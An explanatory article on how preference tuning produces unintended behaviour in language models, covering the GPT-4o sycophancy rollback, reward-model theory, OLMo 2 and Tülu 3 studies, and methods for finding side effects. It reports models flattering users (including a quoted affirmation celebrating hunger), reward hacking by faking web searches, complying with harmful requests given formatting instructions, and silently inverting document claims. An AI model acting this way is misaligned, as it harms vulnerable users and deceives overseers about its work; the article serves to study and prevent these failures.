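The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In a Bloomberg example relayed by DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old version did not remove all such behaviour, because,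 as *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes, ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update made the problem worse.

### What changed in training

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. For each update, staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. The April update included changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

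In its first post about the update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and mentioned ratings only as a regular part of training. The software developer Simon Willison called the post relatively thin. Three days after its first post, OpenAI disclosed that the rating signal was new. It also explained that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

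Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the effects of separate changes can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal favours an honest correction over a flattering answer by 1 point, and two changes each favour flattery by 0.6. The correction still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but flattery leads by 0.2 with both, so training starts to push the model towards flattery.

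This is only OpenAI's early assessment. The company gave no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings. OpenAI also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What the tests reported

The table sets out the evidence that OpenAI had, or lacked, when it decided to launch.

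| Measure | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of each change | Whether the change helped on its own | Favourable |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed datasets | Generally favourable |
| Small-scale user trial (A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Favourable |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions | Did not block the launch |
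| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Unfavourable from some testers |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Undue agreement and flattery | Did not exist in the release process |
| Evaluations of mirroring and emotional reliance | Copying the user's manner; users' dependence on the model | Existed only as research |

The user trial came closest to testing the model under real conditions, but it was not independent of the training. Although its conversations were new, it relied partly on whether users liked an answer, the same kind of judgement used in the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will tend to do well in such a trial because it flatters. The safety evaluations focused on users who try to extract something harmful, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone asking for ordinary advice.

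Only the expert testers gave any warning. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and launched the model because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

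The testers were right this time, but one correct warning isn't enough to judge how reliable such impressions are. We would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI published no count of those cases.

### When preference tuning increases agreement

Reward signals don't need to favour flattery on average to produce more of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the exact condition. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers to such a prompt that agree. Let $M_a$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $M_c$ the same average over the others, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. For the best model under the RLHF objective, the share of agreeing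 answers changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_a - M_c)}{p\,M_a + (1-p)\,M_c}.$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when $M_a$ exceeds $M_c$. Because of the exponential, the highest rewards dominate both averages, so agreement grows if agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. The factor $p(1-p)$ also keeps the change small when the reference model almost never agrees with a given falsehood.

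In the following example, which uses invented rewards, a user has suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. The last three columns give the shares after optimisation, ordered from the strongest KL penalty to the weakest.

| Answer | Reward | Before tuning | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1 | 80% | 80.3% | 65.3% | 22.5% |
| Lukewarm agreement | 0 | 15% | 13.6% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
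| Enthusiastic agreement | 3 | 5% | 6.1% | 30.2% | 76.9% |
| All agreement | 0.75 on average | 20% | 19.7% | 34.7% | 77.5% |

Corrections get a higher average reward than agreeing answers (1 against 0.75), and under a strong penalty agreement falls slightly. But enthusiastic agreement gets the highest reward. With a weaker penalty, at $\beta = 1$, $M_a$ is 5.77 and $M_c$ is 2.72, so agreement rises to 34.7%. A developer who tested for sycophancy under a strong penalty could find a small improvement, then make sycophancy much worse by relaxing the penalty.

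Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase, which subtracts $\beta \log(M_a/M_c)$ from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever that number is positive. At $\beta = 1$ the correction is 0.75 and brings agreement back to 20%. However, 87% of the agreeing answers would then be enthusiastic, compared with 25% before tuning, so a test that counts only how often the model agrees would miss the change. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they have not tested it in training.

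In the theory, the rewards come from pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Under weak optimisation, whether agreement increases depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, so it may not increase even if agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten equally likely agreeing answers and prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are then −0.09, so corrections receive slightly higher rewards on average. Under stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 1$, the same rewards would increase agreement.

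To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model was told to write 64 answers endorsing the error and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the team applied best-of-$n$ sampling to an SFT model, sycophancy rose with $n$ on those prompts and fell on the rest.

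This confirms the predicted direction, but the 30% to 40% figure comes from answers that a model was instructed to write, and a model without such instructions might produce a different mix. The reward models also favoured correction on most prompts. Even so, a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version across the full set of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts.

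### How much preference data reward agreement

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that models learn this from preference data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries and choose among four answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid.

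The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
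| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for validation was also justified, because agreeing with a valid claim is correct. In HH-RLHF, the gap was far larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones.

Chatbot Arena is the exception, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm. This estimate may be imprecise, since the study required only 100 pairs per category, which would give a standard error of about 7 points. But the gap in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

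Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, whereas HH-RLHF asked paid crowdworkers to judge answers as if they had made the requests themselves. The figures for invalid moral claims are consistent with people being more lenient towards answers that endorse their own views, but the overall figures are not, because HH-RLHF has the larger gap. The datasets also differ in their topics and models, so the comparison can't show whether self-rating is the cause.

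These results suggest that whether preference data teaches a model to flatter depends on who rates the answers, what the users claim and what the raters are asked to do. They count against the idea that people have a general taste for flattery that any set of labels would pass on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could cause trouble, because if most claims in the data are valid, a reward model may learn that agreement is good without learning to check the claim.

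A weak preference in the labels can have a strong effect on the model. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward difference of 0.35. At $\beta = 0.1$, perfect optimisation would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. A real reward model would not apply the same difference to every prompt, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these labels, so the actual effect is unknown. The comparison also doesn't control for other qualities of the answers. Sharma and colleagues controlled for such qualities in earlier work and found that raters still tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs.

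Sycophancy may also come from AI feedback, not only from human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards from a language-model judge whose instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

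### What a sycophancy test has to separate

A test that simply counts agreement can't distinguish a model that has become more sycophantic from one that has become more accurate. In this invented example, half of the users' claims are true:

| | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Agrees overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| After tuning A | 95% | 15% | 55% |
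| After tuning B | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Tuning A improved the model and tuning B made it worse, but the overall rate is the same. An evaluator therefore needs to know which claims are valid, and should report both kinds of error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a failure to challenge a claim that needs correcting as inappropriate agreement. They count a strong challenge to a valid claim separately, so a developer who tracked only inappropriate agreement could end up with a model that argues with users even when they are right.

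Politeness should be measured separately from sycophancy, because a warm answer can still correct the user, as in "I can see why you'd think so, but the evidence points the other way." The grader classes this kind of answer as a soft challenge, which is not sycophantic. A polite answer that leaves out the correction can be sycophantic. The grader has separate categories for claims with no factual answer, such as a religious belief or a description of how someone feels, because acknowledging a feeling is different from endorsing the conclusion someone draws from it. On 99 held-out examples, the grader matched the experts' verdict on inappropriate agreement 92.9% of the time.

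A wrong answer may also come from a gap in the model's knowledge. Asking the same question without the user's opinion shows whether the model would have made the mistake anyway. Shapira and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a broader definition, which includes answers tailored to look better to evaluators without being better. Measuring sycophancy in this sense would require testing the quality of answers as well as their agreement with the user.

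The test should also hold fixed the information the model is given about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7.0 points on average and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect in ChatGPT could be a different size. But a developer who tests a model without memory and releases it with memory may underestimate its sycophancy, and comparing the test results with the released model's behavior would mix the effect of the profile with the effect of tuning.

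### Release checks after the withdrawal

In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce small updates together with their known limitations.

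The April trial had no measure of sycophancy, but OpenAI had published one by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy scores for answers on a fixed set of conversations resembling real use fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version. In early user trials, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

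According to the same system card, OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A good result on this score is therefore weaker evidence, as it would be for any reward used in training. The agreement between the fixed set and the user trials suggests that the result holds in new conversations, but if the same grader scored both, both miss any sycophancy that the grader fails to detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a related worry that training against visible sycophancy may in the long run teach models to flatter in ways that people don't notice.

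OpenAI later introduced evaluations for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 model update. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the new Instant model did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August version. The company released the model anyway, so a small decline on these tests does not automatically stop a launch.

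### Goblins and a misused browser

OpenAI has since traced a stranger habit to a reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for this personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing either word higher than other answers to the same task.

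The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Only answers with the Nerdy instructions earned the reward, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI believes that reusing model-written answers for SFT spread the habit further, and it found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause.

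The evidence for a cause is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared the rewards given to answers with and without the words. But detection was no better, since no evaluation counted mentions of goblins. Complaints from users and a researcher's encounters with such mentions prompted the first investigation.

GPT-5.1 also introduced a more harmful trait. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended. They knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied, and they conclude that an automated audit of replayed conversations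 would have found this one before launch.

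## OLMo 2 and Tülu 3: side effects in models with public training data

Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because the company published neither the training data nor the model before and after each change. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), a non-profit, publishes both for its OLMo and Tülu models. Anyone can download the model after SFT, the same model after DPO, and the preference pairs AllenAI used for DPO.

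Only the preference stage separates these two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), so comparing them shows whether that stage caused a change in behaviour. To test which preference pairs were responsible, a researcher can remove or relabel some of them, repeat DPO from the same SFT checkpoint and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used OLMo 2 in this way. They found that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the request included a harmless instruction about the answer's form, such as a length limit.

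To measure this, the team searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, for prompts with such an instruction attached. GPT-5-mini picked out those whose underlying request was harmful, and the team sampled 120 of them. The models answered each prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini rated every answer for harm from 0 to 100. Answers that scored above 50 counted as harmful. The SFT model's rate of harmful answers was close to zero with or without the formatting instruction. The DPO model's rate was low without the instruction but reached 7.63% with it.

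An average of 7.63% can include prompts on which the model nearly always complies. Goodfire, where Aranguri is based, published a shorter account of the same work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It reports one prompt on which the DPO model complied in 95% of its answers when the instruction was included and in none when it wasn't. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which complied about 25% of the time. The 120 prompts all follow a narrow pattern, but compliance also jumped on a separate set of more natural prompts.

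The published 95% interval of ±0.36 points understates the uncertainty in the size of the effect. Even 12,000 fully independent answers would give an interval of nearly ±0.5 points. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of 500 answers. That agreement is high enough to show that the rate rose from almost zero, but not to determine the exact rate.

A safety test with only plain harmful requests would have missed the change, because the DPO model still refused those. People often add a word limit or ask for a certain tone, so they could trigger the behaviour without trying to trick the model.

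### From a behaviour to the pairs that taught it

OLMo 2's preference data contain 378,341 pairs, too many to read, so Xiao and Aranguri ranked them by how closely the lesson in each pair resembled the change in the model's behaviour. They represented both the lesson and the change as differences between internal states.

Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the SFT model's internal state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a prompt that the two checkpoints answer differently, the behaviour vector is

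$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar a(x, y_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where $y_{\text{DPO}}$ and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two models' answers. The SFT model reads both answers, although the DPO model wrote one of them, so both states belong to the same model and the subtraction makes sense. A training pair has a vector of the same kind:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(x, y_w) - \bar a(x, y_l).$$

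It points from the rejected answer towards the chosen one, which is roughly the direction in which DPO pushes the model. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

$$\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}} \rVert\, \lVert v_{\text{pair}} \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With two numbers in place of thousands, suppose the behaviour vector is (3, 4). A pair with the vector (4, 3) scores 0.96 and probably encourages the behaviour. A pair with (4, −3) scores 0 and has nothing to do with it, and one with (−3, −4) scores −1 and teaches the opposite.

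A single prompt would give a noisy behaviour vector, so the team averaged over many. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests and sampled answers from both checkpoints, with and without formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests that only the DPO model answered harmfully, and only when given a formatting instruction.

As a check, they doubled the averaged vector and steered the SFT model with it. The model then gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests with formatting instructions, up from 0%, and its answers to the plain requests barely changed. The vector evidently captured this particular behaviour, not harmfulness in general.

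### Retraining on edited data

The ranking only suggests which pairs caused the side effect. To test this, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The 7.63% baseline comes from a model they retrained on the unedited data, so all the models went through the same process.

They compared their ranking with two others. One used gradients to estimate how far each pair would push the model towards harmful answers. The other used GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after each intervention.

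| Pairs selected by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Chance | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |

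Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the behaviour vector cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. Some of the second reduction does not depend on which pairs were chosen, because swapping 30,000 random labels also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Compared with random edits of the same size, the reductions are 57% for removal and 67% for swapping, which are still well outside the range of the random removals.

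When the team removed only 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, choosing them by toxicity rating worked better than choosing them with the behaviour vector, and more than halved the harm. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with toxicity ratings, but the $30 excludes the cost of building the vector, which took 3.2 million sampled answers, each rated by GPT-5-mini. For a single audit, asking a judge about every pair may be cheaper.

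AllenAI had collected the dataset's answers from 20 language models, so the team could also filter more coarsely, by source model. They calculated what share of each model's chosen answers appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing an answer from the four models with the highest shares. A variant of the ranking that compares each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors one by one gave the best result. It lowered the harmful rate to 1.17%, which Goodfire reports as an 84% reduction.

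This is the largest reduction, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than the removal of individual pairs. The team dropped about 93,000 pairs in which the four models had written the chosen answer, almost a quarter of the dataset, as well as pairs in which they had written the rejected answer. The four models were not extreme either, with between 1.1% and 1.4% of their chosen answers among the top 3,000 pairs, compared with 0.8% for the whole dataset. Removing other sets of four models, selected using other rankings, also cut the rate to between 2.3% and 3.3%. A control run without four randomly chosen models would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right ones.

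### Three benchmarks that missed the change

The team also tested the models on school maths problems (GSM8K), on instruction following (IFEval) and on how often they refuse harmless requests (XSTest). The edited versions in this table are those based on the behaviour vector.

| | After SFT | After DPO | DPO, 30,000 pairs removed | DPO, 30,000 pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with a formatting instruction | Near 0% | 7.63% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
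| GSM8K (higher is better) | 53.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| IFEval (higher is better) | 65.2 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| XSTest refusals (lower is better) | 14.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 11.2 |

DPO had improved the model on all three tests. Removing the 30,000 pairs did not change the maths or instruction-following scores by more than the margin of error. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, but they rose almost as much when the team removed random pairs instead, to 8.8. A developer with only these three scores could not have distinguished the model that gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time from the one that gave them 2.86% of the time.

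This result means that the harmful pairs were not needed for the gains, which is good news for anyone who wants to repair the model. But it also means that good scores on these tests are not evidence that the side effect is absent. XSTest is the most relevant test because it measures refusals, but it counts only unnecessary ones, so a model that becomes more willing to answer everything gets a better result.

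Swapping labels lowered the maths score by about four points. Random swaps lowered it by the same amount, so the loss probably comes from having thousands of reversed labels in the data, regardless of which pairs they belong to.

### Reward accuracy on mislabelled pairs

In most of the top-ranked pairs that the team inspected, the prompt is a harmful request, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen answer complies and the rejected answer refuses, so the labels favour complying. This differs from the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where the model refused less often after training even though the labels favoured refusing.

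The labels came from GPT-4o, which graded the answers to each prompt against a rubric. The highest-graded answer was labeled as chosen, and one of the others, picked at random, as rejected. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily rank a harmful answer of the requested length and tone above a refusal. That would also explain why the model learned to comply only when the prompt included such instructions, although nobody has tested this directly.

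On such a pair, reward accuracy counts a model as correct if its implicit reward favours the harmful answer. Let $m$ be the share of mislabelled pairs in a dataset, $g$ the share of correctly labelled pairs on which the model's reward agrees with the label, and $h$ the same share for the mislabelled pairs. Then

$$\text{reward accuracy} = (1-m)\,g + m\,h,$$

while the share of pairs on which the better answer really gets the higher reward is

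$$(1-m)\,g + m\,(1-h).$$

Learning the wrong labels raises $h$, which raises reward accuracy and lowers the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward by the same amount. Suppose 2% of pairs have the wrong label, $g$ is 90%, and training raises $h$ from 10% to 90%. Reward accuracy rises from 88.4% to 90.0%, while the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward falls from 90.0% to 88.4%.

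Held-out pairs drawn at random from the same dataset don't expose the grader's consistent mistakes, because they contain the same kinds of wrong labels in the same proportion. A model that has learned those mistakes will repeat them on the held-out pairs, so held-out reward accuracy rises along with training-set accuracy. Detecting the mistakes requires labels from a different source or reading the model's outputs.

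It is also hard to say how many labels are wrong. Goodfire says the top-ranked pairs often appear mislabelled, but some are debatable. One of the five highest-ranked prompts asks for a poem that mocks a public figure's looks, which some developers would want their model to write. In a pair at the other end of the ranking, the chosen answer refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. If that label is wrong, it favours too much refusal rather than too little. Reward accuracy is calculated as if every label were correct, including those on which a company's own policy staff might disagree.

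### Summaries of claims that a model rejects

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a side effect in Tülu 3 that involves no harmful request. It concerns task faithfulness, which means that a model reports what is in its input or openly states that it is departing from it. For example, a faithful summary of an article that claims the Sun orbits the Earth repeats the claim as the article's conclusion. The summary may add a separate note that the claim is false, but it must not quietly correct it.

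The team wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of research announcements. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim. The confirming version makes a claim the model accepts, and the opposing version makes one it rejects. The models summarised each document in one sentence, and a judge model decided whether the summary was faithful. The judge's verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators on all 100 sampled summaries. The main measure, the FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries for confirming documents minus the share for opposing ones.

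Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 and goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a maths answer is correct. The table includes OLMo 3, which goes through the same stages. Shares are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Faithful, confirming (SFT → DPO) | Faithful, opposing (SFT → DPO) | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Gap in the final model |
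|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 95.9 → 96.2 | 89.6 → 70.1 | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 97.1 → 96.7 | 92.9 → 65.5 | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.3 → 98.1 | 94.3 → 86.8 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.9 → 96.6 | 86.6 → 71.9 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap widened during DPO in all four models, almost entirely because summaries of opposing documents became less faithful. The scores in the confirming column are roughly what a standard summarisation test with uncontroversial sources would measure, and the score for Tülu 3 8B rose by 0.3 points.

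Many of the new errors are hard for a reader to notice. The team calls a summary a silent inversion if it reports the opposite of what the document claims without signaling the change. On documents with false health or science claims or stereotypes about groups, silent inversions by Tülu 3 70B rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO. Summaries that softened the claim rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. By these figures, inversion was already more common than hedging after SFT, although Zahraei and colleagues describe DPO as shifting the main failure from hedging to inversion.

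The figures also depend on the style of the documents, which present every claim as the firm result of a large study. When the team gave seven other models real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses were silent inversions, and hedging was the most common failure. The experiment is stronger as evidence that DPO can cause this side effect than as an estimate of how often users will encounter it.

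### Training without the safety data

One possible cause is the training data that teaches models to refuse, warn or moderate. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 data, with and without the examples that a classifier marked as showing safety behaviour. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

| | Safety score | Gap on safety topics | Gap on facts and maths | Gap overall |
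|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Without the safety data, the final gap on safety topics was 7.5 points smaller. The two models had also been through different SFT stages, so the effect of DPO has to be considered separately. DPO added 23.3 points to this gap with all the data and 18.0 points without the safety data. On facts and maths, removing the safety data made the gap larger.

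These figures don't fully support the paper's claim that safety supervision is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. About four fifths of the gap remained after the team removed the safety data, and the model's safety score fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The classifier may have missed some relevant examples, or most of the effect could come from ordinary preference data. If graders generally prefer true statements to false ones, a model may learn to state what is true even when asked to report what a document says.

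### Two verdicts on the reward model

The team then asked whether AllenAI's released reward model for Tülu 3 favours faithful answers. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so the reward model's scores are only indirect evidence about the preference data. For each opposing claim, they filled in fixed templates to make one faithful and one unfaithful response, which kept length and fluency the same. They did this for summaries and for answers to a question about the document, making 1,880 comparisons.

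| Topic of the document | Faithful response scored higher | Average lead of the faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Contested political, moral and scientific questions | 97.4% | 3.23 |
| Safety topics | 78.6% | 0.78 |
| of which health | 50.0% | 0.10 |
| Facts and maths | 78.0% | 1.19 |
| of which plain facts | 23.1% | −1.06 |

The reward model preferred faithful responses overall, though much less clearly on safety topics than on contested questions. For plain facts, it usually preferred the response that contradicted the document. That response was factually correct but summarized the document inaccurately.

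A second comparison used answers written by models. On safety topics, unfaithful answers now scored 0.07 points higher than faithful ones, a difference well within the range of chance ($p = 0.49$). Zahraei and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two comparisons to writing quality. The model-written unfaithful answers are fluent, well-organised corrections, and those qualities raise their reward scores, while the unfaithful templates are cruder.

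They also scored answers that models wrote at successive points in DPO training. For OLMo 3 7B, faithful answers on safety topics scored lower at all eight points between steps 50 and 400, by 0.40 to 0.50. For Tülu 3 8B, they scored lower at all ten points between steps 100 and 1,000, by 0.12 to 0.23, but only four of these differences were statistically significant. On contested questions, faithful answers scored higher throughout. The differences on safety topics are small but consistent, although checkpoints from one training run are too closely related to count as independent tests.

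The team treats the templates as its main result because they are better controlled. The templates show whether the reward model gives higher scores for faithfulness when everything else is equal, which is rarely the case in training. A model that learns from whole answers is rewarded for fluency and accuracy as well as faithfulness, so the second comparison is a better guide to what optimisation against this reward model would encourage.

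Even the controlled figures don't predict the size of the side effect. The reward model ranked the faithful response higher about equally often on safety topics and on facts and maths, but the gap after DPO in Tülu 3 8B was 52.4 points on safety topics and 21.0 on facts and maths.

The language model's own probabilities have a similar limit. The team sampled summaries from the final version of OLMo 3 7B and checked how each earlier checkpoint ranked the faithful ones against the unfaithful ones. On safety topics, the preference for faithful summaries dropped at the DPO stage but stayed above 50% throughout, so a developer who checked only which kind of summary the model ranked higher would have missed the drop.

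### New pairs that reward faithful summaries

Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B with 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer summarized an opposing document faithfully and the rejected answer summarized it unfaithfully. The gap was 10.7 points, down from 21.6 for AllenAI's DPO model, and the share of faithful summaries of opposing documents was 86.7%, up from 74.1%.

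On safety topics, the retrained model summarised 85.0% of opposing documents faithfully, slightly below the SFT checkpoint's 86.0% with the same prompt. The 1,119 pairs replaced AllenAI's preference data instead of being added to it, so much of the improvement may come from leaving the original data out. It is not known whether the new pairs would still help if mixed with the original ones. The team did not test the retrained model's general abilities or safety, so it is also unclear how much of the intended benefit of AllenAI's DPO stage was lost.

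## Finding side effects that no test was written for

Zahraei and colleagues could measure unfaithful summaries because they suspected the problem and wrote documents to test for it. OpenAI had no test that counted mentions of goblins, so it first heard about them from users. A fixed benchmark covers only the changes its designers thought of, but tuning can change a model in many other ways. Two teams have tried to find side effects without deciding in advance what to look for. One has a language model describe how two models' answers differ. The other searches the preference pairs for patterns before training begins.

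### Describing how two models differ

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a procedure for comparing a model before and after some change. They drew prompts from TruthfulQA, from BOLD, a set of 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, and from Persona, the "would you say this?" prompts that Razin and colleagues used for their one-word answers. Persona has 135 categories of 1,000 statements each. The procedure has five steps:

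1. Sort the prompts into groups with similar meanings, and have both models answer them in free text.
2. Set some prompts in each group aside. From the rest, show GPT-5 about 20 answers by each model and ask it to describe, in at most 100 words, how their content differs. This description is the hypothesis.
3. Give a different language model, the judge, the hypothesis and one answer to a set-aside prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half of them from each model.
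4. Test whether the original model's answers score higher than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.
5. Have GPT-5 summarise the hypotheses that passed.

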